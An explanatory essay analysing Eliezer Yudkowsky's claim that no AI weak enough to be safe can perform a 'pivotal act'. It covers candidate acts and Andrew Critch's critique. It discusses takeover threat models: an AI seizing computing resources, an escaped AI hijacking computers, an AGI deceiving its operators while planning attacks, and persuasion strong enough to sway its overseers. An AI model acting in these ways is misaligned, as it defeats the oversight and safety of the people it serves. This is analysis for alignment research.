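# "No pivotal weak acts": Yudkowsky's claim that an AI weak enough to be safe cannot end the period of AI risk

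## What the claim says and the terms it uses

"No pivotal weak acts" is Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that any AI able to stop everyone else from building a lethal AI is already strong enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the claim on 5 June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. The post concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can reason and act across domains at least as well as humans. He expects AGI to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like present methods. If he is right about weak acts, nobody can prevent this by building an AI too weak to hurt anybody and using it to stop all the other developers in time.

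This claim is the seventh of the post's 43 numbered points. In the opening part, points 1 to 9, Yudkowsky argues that humanity has to face the problem at a certain minimum level of difficulty. He gives most of his reasons for thinking alignment is hard later in the post, where alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its builders intend. In point 7 he argues that one way of avoiding alignment won't work, which is a separate question from how hard alignment is.

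### How the list arrives at point 7

In point 4 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that the obvious alternative, not building AGI at all, would only delay the danger, even if all the powerful actors held back together. GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI models, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too, followed by ever weaker actors with ever smaller shares of the world's computing power. He allows an exception if progress in both hardware and software stops completely across the whole Earth.

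MIRI has since based its policy work on that exception. According to its January 2024 strategy update, it began in 2023 to seek an agreement among the major governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. In May 2026 it was still pointing to calls for an international ban on superintelligence (MIRI, 2026). People disagree about whether point 4 left room for this. One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* takes the point to be that powerful actors can delay AGI by not building it, but that someone in a small country with GPUs eventually will. The commenter adds that a treaty would of course help a great deal. The wording favours that reading, since Yudkowsky's sentence contains an "unless".

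Point 5 argues that developers can't end the danger by building only a weak AI. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but would not prevent Facebook AI Research (his stock example of a rival that scorns safety worries) from destroying the world six months later. He had earlier called this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. When people ask why nobody restricts AI to some task that sounds harmless, he usually replies that this would not stop other developers from building dangerous AI. In other cases, he replies that the task itself requires a dangerous AI.

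In point 6, Yudkowsky says that while only one or a few actors have AGI, somebody has to perform a "pivotal act", one large deed that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. In point 7, he says that "nothing which can do that is passively safe in virtue of its weakness", meaning that no AI able to perform the act would be too weak to do harm. The deadlines he gives vary from point to point (six months, a year, two years, and once "six months or three years"), but his reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figure.

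### What makes an act pivotal

The term "pivotal act" is older than the list. According to Raemon's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), it appeared in 2015 on Arbital, an online reference work for which Yudkowsky wrote many of the alignment articles, and caught on only when MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. Raemon thought most people had picked up the term from context and never read the Arbital article.

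Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The term originally covered any event that settled humanity's fate, including an AI exterminating everyone. That made questions such as "what is the easiest pivotal act?" nearly useless, because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it. The article added "positive" in late 2021 to match how researchers had come to use the term. It now limits pivotal acts to good events, calls bad ones "existential catastrophes", and uses "astronomically significant events" for both.

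Arbital also marks the term as "guarded", asking readers not to stretch it through long chains of argument. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher wants to write about truckers who lose their jobs to robotic vehicles, a paper the researcher is sure to be able to finish. The researcher can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each step might be true, but the paper would be only one small influence among many, and arguments of this sort can make almost anything relevant to the fate of the world. Arbital concedes that nobody would need such a rule if solid numbers existed for the effect of each project. Because they don't, the article sorts projects by kind.

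An act can be pivotal without solving alignment. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, so each of them has more than a year to think for every hour that passes. They might still fail, but the act counts as pivotal because they no longer have to work at the same speed as everyone they are racing. Curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market do not count. A world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

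The article illustrates what counts as pivotal with a deck of cards. Red aces are superintelligences that turn out well, and black aces are ones that turn out badly. Dealing continues until an ace comes up or some other card ends the game. A card that raises the share of red among the remaining aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though the game continues. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and a card that only slows the dealing by 1% is not pivotal either.

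Arbital gives no cut-off between a gain of one percentage point and a gain of eighty. This matters because ten gains of four points each would raise the odds from 50% to 90%, yet perhaps none of them would count as pivotal. Paul Christiano, the best-known critic of the idea that a single act must be decisive, hopes for gains of roughly this kind.

Raemon complained in 2022 that people had begun to use "pivotal" for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a way of using the time. For example, a six-year delay would be enough if some second plan were sure to succeed provided humanity survived those six years. Others disliked the term itself. One wanted to drop it because it draws a sharp line across a continuous range of actions. Another gave up partway through the Arbital article, suspecting that the "AI alignment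 researchers" whose usage it reports were half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. That suspicion is fair about how the word spread, but it doesn't bear on whether a pivotal weak act exists.

*AGI Ruin* uses "pivotal act" more narrowly than Arbital does. Under Arbital's definition, a large enough increase in human intelligence would count. In points 6 and 7 of *AGI Ruin*, the act has to stop other people's AGI.

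### The three conditions on a weak one

A pivotal weak act has to meet three conditions at once, and the claim is that nothing meets them all.

The AI that performs a pivotal weak act must be passively safe. Yudkowsky explains in point 10 that such a system poses no threat even if it is unaligned, so its builders don't need to know anything about its goals. In point 9, he contrasts this with a nuclear core, which stays safe only while people actively maintain the features that prevent a meltdown. In his view, nothing substantially smarter than its users is passively safe at any realistic level of capability, because an AI can influence people through the output they read.

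The act must also be sufficient: it must stop every other AGI, not just the nearest competitor. Yudkowsky's example of an insufficient act is setting GPT-4, then an unreleased language model, loose on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments. He grants that this would be "cool" but says it would not stop Facebook, and that even if it did, an open-source group might destroy the world a year later.

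Finally, the act must be something that humans cannot already do without the AI, since otherwise there would be no reason to wait for one. An international ban on AGI that governments could agree to today would not be a counterexample to point 7, however well it worked, because it would not need an AI. Yudkowsky argues in the list that no such solution is available, because the other developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone who would try to stop them.

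If capability could be measured on a single scale, a pivotal weak act would have to require more than people can manage unaided but less than the level at which an AI becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky claims that no pivotal act falls in that range. Real systems are better at some tasks than others, and Yudkowsky has shown interest in one such uneven case, an AI that only proves theorems.

Yudkowsky states a stronger and a weaker version of the claim. In point 7, he says that no pivotal weak act exists and that there is no reason why one should. In point 11, where he returns to the subject while discussing training, he says that such acts "aren't known, and not for want of people looking for them". Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On AGI Ruin* (2022) gives the weaker version, that all known pivotal acts require a powerful AGI. A failed search directly supports the weaker version, but it supports the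 stronger one only to the extent that the search was thorough. Andrew Critch quotes point 7 in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) with the words "I believe correctly", although he objects to the plans that people have built on the claim.

### "Burn all GPUs" and where the reasoning came from

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", in which an AGI would design microscopic machines that spread through the open air, find the chips and destroy them. He does not advocate this, because the machines would have to operate in the complicated outside world, which would make the AI behind them needlessly hard to align. He uses the example as a "mild overestimate" of the power an act needs to stop the next developer. He adds that if it were not an overestimate, burning the GPUs would be the least demanding pivotal act and hence the correct answer, and he could no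 longer deny proposing it.

Yudkowsky tests other people's alignment proposals by asking how one would use them to align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. Often the proposal covers only systems too weak to do that, or it describes a system that could do it but would not be easy to align.

Yudkowsky also has a more tactical reason for using this example. He thinks every known pivotal act is outside the Overton window, the range of proposals acceptable in public debate, and he expects that to remain true. By using an act he disowns, he can discuss the scale of the task and still tell indignant listeners that he doesn't plan to do it. In 2021 he said he had an easier act in mind, also outside the window, but he didn't name it. The example therefore gives outsiders an upper bound on the power required, but they have only his word that the true requirement is just below it.

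That remark comes from a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo on 5 September 2021, in which most of points 4 to 7 already appear. Yudkowsky began with the best case he could imagine, in which only a very few actors have AGI for 3 months to 2 years, few enough that they could all decide not to scale it up to a lethal level. After that, too many people have the code. Somebody must use the interval to do something that prevents the world's destruction, and it must be something people couldn't do without AGI, or they could do it now. Scott Alexander (2022), in *Practically-A-Book Review*, retold this as a dilemma for good people who reach AGI first. Either they build the kind of superintelligence that will probably go disastrously wrong, or they waste their lead until some idiot builds it. A pivotal weak act would let them avoid both outcomes.

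For some years before that, MIRI had been looking for the weakest AI that could end the period of AI risk. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) argued that humanity needs a stable period in which to think without hurry if it is to reach a good long-term future, and that it must first end the "acute risk period". This is the time during which some developer could build an AGI that destroys the world and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI expected that only AGI would supply the necessary technology soon enough, so it recommended a "minimal aligned AGI", with the bare minimum of capabilities for ending the acute risk period.

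Some readers took this for permission to do the bare minimum of safety work. Rob Bensinger of MIRI corrected them in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*. He explained that each extra capability is one more thing to align, so a system should have few of them, but a good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the system turns out far smarter than its builders intended. In 2017, then, limiting capability was meant to supplement alignment work, not replace it. In point 7, Yudkowsky goes further and argues that even the minimal system would be too strong to count as passively safe.

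### What the claim does not assert

Point 7 does not rule out a strong AI performing a pivotal act safely, and Yudkowsky's scheme requires one that can. In point 9 he describes such a system as one that could kill everybody but that its builders have successfully designed not to. He would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he says he would not care what method its builders had used.

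Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple methods that turn out to work, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He is pessimistic because he thinks people will have to find those methods without the textbook, before the deadline in point 4, and get them right on the first try with a system strong enough that a mistake kills everyone.

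## The argument, tested on proposed acts

Yudkowsky never sets out point 7 as a formal argument, but the points around it in *AGI Ruin* supply the steps.

1. A pivotal act has to stop every rival developer, including those who reach AGI later.
2. The rivals are about as able as whoever performs the act, and they don't want to stop, so people can't stop them unaided.
3. The AI therefore has to supply thinking that people lack.
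4. An AI that can think well enough to perform the act can think equally well about dangerous tasks, so it isn't safe through weakness.

The first premise is mostly a matter of definition, since Yudkowsky uses "pivotal act" only for actions that stop other people's AGI. The other three are claims about the world that could turn out to be false.

The fourth is point 8 of the list, where Yudkowsky argues that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but cannot drive blue ones, because any method that works for red cars also works for blue cars. In his September 2021 conversation with Ngo, he added that a builder might still aim for a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to. Its safety would then depend on its alignment rather than on weakness. As evidence that abilities generalise, he cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need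 separate training for many domains, but GPT-3 generalised across them even more readily than Yudkowsky had argued AI would.

As evidence on the other side, Ngo pointed out in a write-up of his views that month that systems had succeeded at chess, Go and protein folding with far less generality than people had thought those problems required.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects the opinions of eight Google DeepMind researchers on each point in Yudkowsky's list. Point 8 was among the points they agreed on most, while point 7 was among the most divisive. One researcher accepted point 7 only if a pivotal act has to "prevent any other AGI from coming into existence". So this small group, at least, is more likely to doubt one of the first three premises than the fourth.

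### Tasks that lack labour

The step from premise 2 to premise 3 leaves out tasks that people know how to do but lack the working hours to finish. Many thousands of copies of an AI no cleverer than an ordinary engineer might finish such a task in a month, even if it would take the whole profession decades.

The DeepMind researcher who rejected point 7 came close to this objection, suggesting that there may be engineering solutions that don't need an AI with much general-purpose agency. The objection is also a reply to a common defence of point 7, that an AI weak enough to be safe without alignment can do only what a committed group of humans could do. That may be true if the humans have unlimited time, but it is little help if they would need fifty years and have only two.

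Yudkowsky grants part of this. In a later conversation with Ngo, he said that once AI can do a thing at all, it can soon do more of it than the whole human species. But he denied that a large volume of output amounts to science. Universities already run what he called publication factories, whose staff rearrange scientific sentences into plausible new papers, and he thinks they produce very little real progress.

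That reply works for acts that depend on new science, such as designing microscopic machines, but not for every kind of task. Formal verification, in which an engineer writes a mathematical proof that a program has some property, is slow even for people who know how to do it. The proof for one small operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. Premise 3 is therefore too strong as worded.

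The argument can be repaired, because rivals will have abundant AI labour too. If they are only months behind, they will soon be running as many copies of an equally good AI, and extra labour will help only with a task that the rivals' labour can't undo. Labour in bulk may also not be passively safe, since a million copies working together around the clock could be dangerous even if one copy is not. The labour objection still weakens the argument, but whether it makes a pivotal act possible for a weak AI depends on the act.

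### The failed search and the symmetry argument

Yudkowsky also argues from the fact that people have looked for a pivotal weak act and haven't found one. In an online question-and-answer thread on AGI safety, a reader objected that his language was very confident and that it is hard to prove a negative. Another commenter agreed, but argued that a developer who wants to perform a pivotal act thinks the other laboratories' plans are bad and needs an AI able to disrupt them. Since the developer is also a laboratory with a plan, the AI could presumably defeat that plan too, which would include taking full control of the data centre it runs on. The commenter conceded that this does not lead directly to the end of the world.

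The symmetry argument works well against acts that overpower people. It assumes that the developer's own defences are no better than everyone else's, which is plausible if premise 2 is true. It is much weaker against acts that work by agreement or by making something sturdier, since an AI could help rivals reach a bargain without being able to break into anything.

Few people took part in the failed search for a pivotal weak act, and most of them searched before any AI system had the lopsided abilities of today's systems. The public record is also incomplete, because Yudkowsky withheld the act he thought easier than burning GPUs. The search is decent evidence that no pivotal weak act is obvious, but a stronger conclusion requires examining the candidates.

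### Theorem proving

Yudkowsky took one candidate seriously, an AI that only proves theorems. In September 2021, Ngo asked whether his view ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that it ruled out very little. If a pivotal act needed only an AI that proved theorems, without having to explain them to humans, he would be "extremely interested", and building such an AI would immediately become the obvious line of research. He added that he wouldn't know how to build even that AI without killing everybody.

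Ngo imagined training an AI on theorems, perhaps with one system setting problems for another to solve. He thought the AI could far exceed human ability without acquiring goals about the outside world. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was underestimating how much theorem proving has in common with other tasks, since humans prove theorems with the same reasoning they use to chip handaxes and deal with one another.

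Yudkowsky allowed one special case. Suppose aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory that he thought was only slightly beyond human reach. A "shallow mind" might then save the world by memorising a vast number of patterns from mathematical proofs and searching through them very deeply, though he wasn't sure this would work. The example needs the aliens' offer because proving the conjecture would not otherwise save the world.

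Later that month, in a comment on Ngo's write-up, Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends", referring to a famous unsolved problem about how the prime numbers are distributed. He was forecasting the order of events, not promising that such an AI would be harmless. He was less comfortable with an AI that designs nanomachinery, and he said it was no coincidence that nanomachinery offers a path to pivotal impact while the Riemann hypothesis does not.

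On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after several independently written checkers had checked it. The verification shows why theorem proving is such an attractive candidate, since people can use the result without trusting the AI that produced it or following its reasoning.

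Yudkowsky sounded unhappy about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he called the problem the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which is short of weapons grade but made by a process that may reach it. He worries that the same methods should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including making better AI. He had named the hypothesis as a danger threshold before the proof, as *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) notes.

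Yudkowsky's remarks of 2021 and 2026 can both be true, despite the tension between them. In 2021 he was talking about what a proof could do for the world, and in 2026 about what else the prover could learn to do. If he is right both times, theorem proving at this level is a poor candidate for a pivotal weak act, because an AI that can do it is no longer safely weak and its proofs still don't stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

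Snider is more hopeful. Superhuman research has arrived before AIs with broad autonomy in the real world, and Snider considers this order lucky and a reason to think AI might yet do useful alignment research. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, similarly suggests that this kind of intelligence might not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

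Either of them may be right about the danger, but neither has described an AI that is safe because it is weak. Snider is reassured because Claude can be trusted to work unsupervised on a computer for weeks, but that trustworthiness comes from its training rather than from weakness. Claude is also a general model that writes software and holds conversations, so its success is little evidence that the mind Ngo describes, which understands only mathematics, could have done the same.

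An AI can be dangerous even when the question it is asked to solve is harmless. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes an old thought experiment, possibly from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which people give an AI the job of proving the hypothesis. To get enough computing power, it converts the whole solar system into hardware, which kills everyone.

The larger problem is that nobody has named a theorem whose proof would be enough to stop a rival developer. If anything, published mathematics seems to help rivals. The timeline of advances in Alpöge's announcement begins with a result that OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, released on 6 October, six weeks before the proof was complete.

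### Better public debate

Yudkowsky's own example of a weak act is the chatbot on Twitter. Chatbots far stronger than GPT-4 are now in everyday use, and they have not stopped developers from racing to build more powerful AI.

A defender could say that nobody has tried using them on the problem. Some of the DeepMind researchers thought AI could help here, and one researcher's list of better uses for an AGI than a pivotal act included explaining the risks of misalignment and getting people to adopt stronger restrictions. But people can already explain the risks and argue for restrictions. If a chatbot only helps them do it faster, the decisive step is still an agreement between governments or companies, such as an international halt, which does not require AI.

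To make persuasion itself the decisive step, the AI would have to convince developers who have heard the arguments before and stand to lose billions of dollars if they accept them, in every country where someone might build an AGI. An AI that could reliably change those minds could also change its operators' minds, so the symmetry argument applies in full. Persuasion seems to be either too weak to be pivotal or too strong to be safe, and I know of no reason to expect a level in between that is both pivotal and safe.

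### Emulated researchers

Arbital's fifty sped-up researchers do much better on sufficiency. In the six months Yudkowsky sometimes allows before the next developer catches up, each could do about 5,000 years of thinking. Supporters add that thousands of such copies could watch AI projects worldwide and step in just before one became dangerous, without destroying anybody's property.

People clearly can't emulate a human brain today. It would require scanning a living brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. An AI that could work out how would have to be very good at neuroscience and probably at nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky counts as a lethally dangerous field for an AI to work in. Critics also argue that an emulation is itself a human-level mind on a computer, so by the time anyone can make one, someone may well have built an AI that thinks at least as well by an easier route.

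The researchers wouldn't be weak either. Fifty people thinking that fast could outmanoeuvre the rest of humanity, which would be relying on their good intentions.

### Securing the world's software

Software security is the best test of the labour objection, because AI has already done security work that people knew how to do but could rarely afford. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

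A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what it should do, and somebody has to get that statement right. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, report in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that writing specifications and choosing assumptions have become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce.

Suppose every important program in the world were free of exploitable flaws. An escaped AI would find it much harder to take over other people's computers, which is one of the routes to disaster that Yudkowsky lists. But a rival developer could still train an AI on its own chips, and its data centres would be safer from interference. Securing software is worth doing, and it may be the nearest thing to a large, useful task for a fairly weak AI, but it wouldn't stop someone from building the next AGI.

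### Separating useful skill from dangerous skill

Security work also bears on premise 4, because finding a flaw to fix it is so close to finding one to exploit it. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in hacking ability, released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. This limited who could use the model, but the model could still attack as well as defend.

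One company's decision to restrict access doesn't prove that the skills can't be separated, and hacking may be unusually hard to separate because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A protein-folding program shows that narrow skill is possible, since it never learns to write code. Premise 4 looks stronger for general models than for systems that were narrow from the start, but those narrow systems have no pivotal act to perform.

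### Burning the GPUs might not be enough

Several critics have objected that burning all GPUs, Yudkowsky's own benchmark for a pivotal act, would not be pivotal, because people would build new ones. The factories would still be standing, and their owners would have good reason to restart them.

Yudkowsky discussed a harsher version of this in 2021 with the researcher Carl Shulman, in the comments on Ngo's write-up. They imagined aliens seizing ASML, the company whose lithography machines every maker of advanced chips depends on. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, many from specialised suppliers. Shulman guessed that the world would need between two and ten years to rebuild the capacity, and Yudkowsky thought that sounded reasonable. Destroying only the finished chips would presumably cause a shorter delay.

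A delay of even a few years would meet some of the deadlines in *AGI Ruin*, but humanity would face the same problem again unless somebody used the time well. To make the effect last, the machines would have to stay in the air, keep destroying chips, and recognise new designs meant to evade them, all against the wishes of most of the world. Some critics conclude that any real pivotal act amounts to an AI-backed world government. Yudkowsky called burning all GPUs a mild overestimate of the power required. If these critics are right, burning them once is an underestimate, and a weak AI is even further from being able to perform a pivotal act.

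## Critch's response: many institutions instead of one actor

Anyone who burned the world's GPUs would have to hold off the rest of the world afterwards. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had objected to plans of this kind even before *AGI Ruin* appeared on 5 June 2022. His *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, published on 19 April, criticises the idea that a team with a safe AGI should use it to shut down all other AGI projects by force. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published on 17 June, Critch accepts Yudkowsky's point 7 but concludes that no single actor should be trying to transform the world alone, whereas Yudkowsky concludes that somebody needs a powerful AI and has to align it.

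### The harm of planning to use force

Critch counts a plan as forcible if it violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, even if nobody gets hurt. His examples include hacking into competitors' computers to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, and generating mass media campaigns to get competitors closed down by legal means. Demonstrating a powerful weapon and telling competitors to shut down "or else" also counts.

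He thinks such a plan does damage years before anyone has the AGI it requires. The organisation has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, and they find it hard to collaborate in good faith with outsiders. As the staff grows, an "us against the world" attitude becomes harder to sustain, and new employees with ordinary opinions start to look like possible defectors. If the team does get a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut the team down or defend themselves.

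Competitors will also hear about the plan, if only because people change jobs. They then have a reason to race, to keep some control over the future, and a reason to fear being injured if a raid on their hardware goes wrong. Critch expects both to make them take more risks. In June he added that a chief executive could worry that an employee willing to break into other companies for the greater good might one day slip out with a thumb drive and deploy an AGI against the employer.

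These are predictions about how organisations behave, and Critch gives no case histories to support them. He also says that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to endorse the plan, so he had no prominent example. The predictions are still plausible, and they apply even if the AGI works exactly as its builders intended.

### Must the first lab do it?

Critch had heard the argument for forcible shutdown from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. They start from two premises that he accepts. The first is that AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it with great care. The second is that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI. They conclude that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

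Critch would change "the group allows" to "the world allows". His main objection is that people outside the group could also stop the dangerous projects. A company will probably develop some surprising capabilities on the way to AGI, and it can demonstrate them to neutral, influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation, so the company doesn't have to do everything itself at the last minute.

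Critch does want humanity to have tools for destroying hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse. Someone might need them if an AGI leaked onto the internet, or if an irresponsible country was developing one unsafely. He objects to AGI companies building the tools, partly because an AGI that plans such an attack could be deceiving its operators.

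Several readers denied that anyone was committing a fallacy. One wrote that people who favour forcible shutdown are simply more pessimistic about convincing global institutions, and that telling them this is the UN's job does little good if they have no way of making the UN care. That seems right. The argument has an unstated premise that nobody else will act in time, and anyone who believes this will find the conclusion much harder to reject.

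John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, attacked Critch's optimism by asking how a demonstration of AI capabilities would lead governments to prevent dangerous AI jointly when they had not even banned gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more infectious or deadly. Yudkowsky made the same comparison, saying that such a ban ought to be vastly simpler than the emergency tools. He called the tools "obviously impossible in real life" and said he would give Critch credit if they ever came about.

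In the comment thread *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, Wentworth adds that Critch lists the problems with acting alone without comparing them to the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. He says Critch would have to show either that acting alone is bad enough that avoiding it justifies a much higher risk of extinction, or that it wouldn't lower that risk much more than a joint effort would. Critch replies that an act can't come from nowhere, and that Wentworth is ignoring how the intention to act alone affects everyone else in the years beforehand. Wentworth answers that he understands the argument but still believes that aiming to act alone makes success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after other people have reacted to the plan.

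Wentworth is right that the comparison is missing, but he doesn't support his own estimate either. Another participant in the thread points out that every government on Earth would treat the team that melted the GPUs as an enemy. The team would need an AI that could defeat those governments' armed forces, and the team would then have to govern the world or persuade existing governments to adopt its programme. This isn't obviously easier than convincing governments in the first place.

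One engineer who commented on Critch's post argued that a pivotal act would also take a long time to carry out, because design is a tiny part of building anything. A lab that wanted nanomachines would need new kinds of factory, parts with delivery times of 12 to 52 weeks, and many contractors, some of whom would reveal the plan. The engineer compared this with Stuxnet, a computer worm that was probably the work of two states. Stuxnet was designed for a single target whose hardware its makers knew exactly, and it destroyed perhaps a tenth of Iran's uranium centrifuges. A pivotal act would have to reach every target. A superintelligence might find ways round these obstacles, but needing one would count against the idea that a weak AI is enough.

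### The AI immune system

In his June post, Critch separates an outcome from how people bring it about. His example of an outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI.

If one institution imposed this system on the world, that would be a pivotal act. Critch calls it a pivotal process if instead one company designs the emitters, another manufactures them, several states install them in their own territory, and other groups secure different parts of the internet. The world ends up with the same equipment either way. He asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the system would make humanity safe, though he says it would need many more details and improvements to do so.

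Critch thinks a process involving many institutions is safer because it happens piece by piece and doesn't change the whole world at once. He also thinks it is easier, because people aren't constantly alarmed by someone's plan to change the world drastically and no lab has to staff itself with people who think like villains. He concedes that the coordination problems are very hard and doesn't predict that humanity will solve them.

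Dividing the work doesn't make any piece of it technically easier. Someone still has to secure the internet well enough to keep out a rogue AI, and if that takes a dangerously capable AI, several companies sharing the job will face the same alignment problem as one. But a process can change the amount of resistance. Yudkowsky assumes that other developers don't want to stop, which is why stopping them takes so much power. If their own governments agree to stop them, it takes much less. In that case, developers stop mostly because of the agreement, which people can negotiate without waiting for AI. This is how Critch can accept point 7 and still hope for a pivotal outcome.

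### Yudkowsky and Bensinger reply

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the immune system sounds mild only because the description is vague. He asked what "way more secure" means, and whether it requires superhuman AIs to rewrite the world's software so that nobody can hack it, even through flaws in the chips. He also asked how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, what violence it would use on countries that refused, whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary, and that nobody can tell whether Critch's proposal is less scary until it is more specific.

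Yudkowsky added the dictatorship; Critch had described states and companies acting separately. But the questions about enforcement are fair. A network that destroys equipment in every country has to operate even in countries that object, or someone can build an AGI there.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI was happy to consider pivotal processes as well as pivotal acts, but didn't want Critch to rule out acts. He suspected that something fairly local and discrete would be necessary, though perhaps less extreme than melting GPUs. He also feared that plans with many actors and layers would make it harder to see which step would save the world, and so harder to spot flaws, and that committees would slow down otherwise promising projects.

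Bensinger thinks Critch's use of "safer" conflates being less likely to cause harm with making harm less likely to occur. His example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. This reduced the risk of harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did far more damage. Bensinger wants the whole AI field to slow down today. But once a careful group is building and aligning its AGI, he expects less careful groups to be moving faster, so any unnecessary step would leave the careful group less time for alignment or make it finish too late.

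Bensinger also dislikes the stigma around discussing pivotal acts. He thinks even someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need one should want people to be able to discuss it openly, because a team that has never thought it through may rush into it at the last minute. This only partly answers the April post, because the harms Critch describes come mostly from companies that adopt the plan, and researchers can discuss it openly without any company adopting it. But Critch had also hoped to reduce loose talk about melting chip factories, because it could frighten people who don't realise the speaker is exaggerating, and Bensinger has reason to worry that serious talk would stop too.

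Another commenter complained that looking for "pivotal" acts makes people overlook small changes that might add up. This is closer to Christiano's objection than to Critch's. Someone else thought the real disagreement was whether any process could plausibly reach a pivotal outcome. If none could, the advantages of processes in general would hardly matter.

### Have demonstrations brought regulation?

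Critch's forecast that surprising capabilities would win over outsiders suggests a use for weak AI that Yudkowsky's argument leaves out. The AI would only have to be alarming enough to change what governments are willing to do, and governments would then take the remaining steps themselves. It wouldn't need to think of anything that people can't, but people couldn't produce this kind of evidence without it. The evidence might set off a pivotal process, though it wouldn't be a pivotal act by the AI.

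Critch described a company showing selected outsiders a surprising capability short of AGI. Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026, comes close to this, though Anthropic set the limits itself.

On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham calls for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warns that AI may soon be improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. So far the compact is a diplomatic aim and binds nobody. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

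The United States has had binding restrictions on exports of AI chips to China since October 2022, and some of Critch's readers took them as proof that governments would treat AI more seriously than gain-of-function research. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the licensing requirement to advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These controls show that a government will accept large costs to hold back a rival's AI, but they don't limit what American companies may train. On the day the newer rule took effect, Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that the US opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*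 (2026).

Critch was right that capable systems would get the attention of people with power. But more than four years after his post, there is still no binding limit on how powerful an AI the leading American companies may build, and his argument needs a limit of that kind. So far, events have supported Wentworth's doubts more than Critch's hopes. Such a limit may yet come, since governments often act quickly after a long delay.

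### A treaty to halt superintelligence

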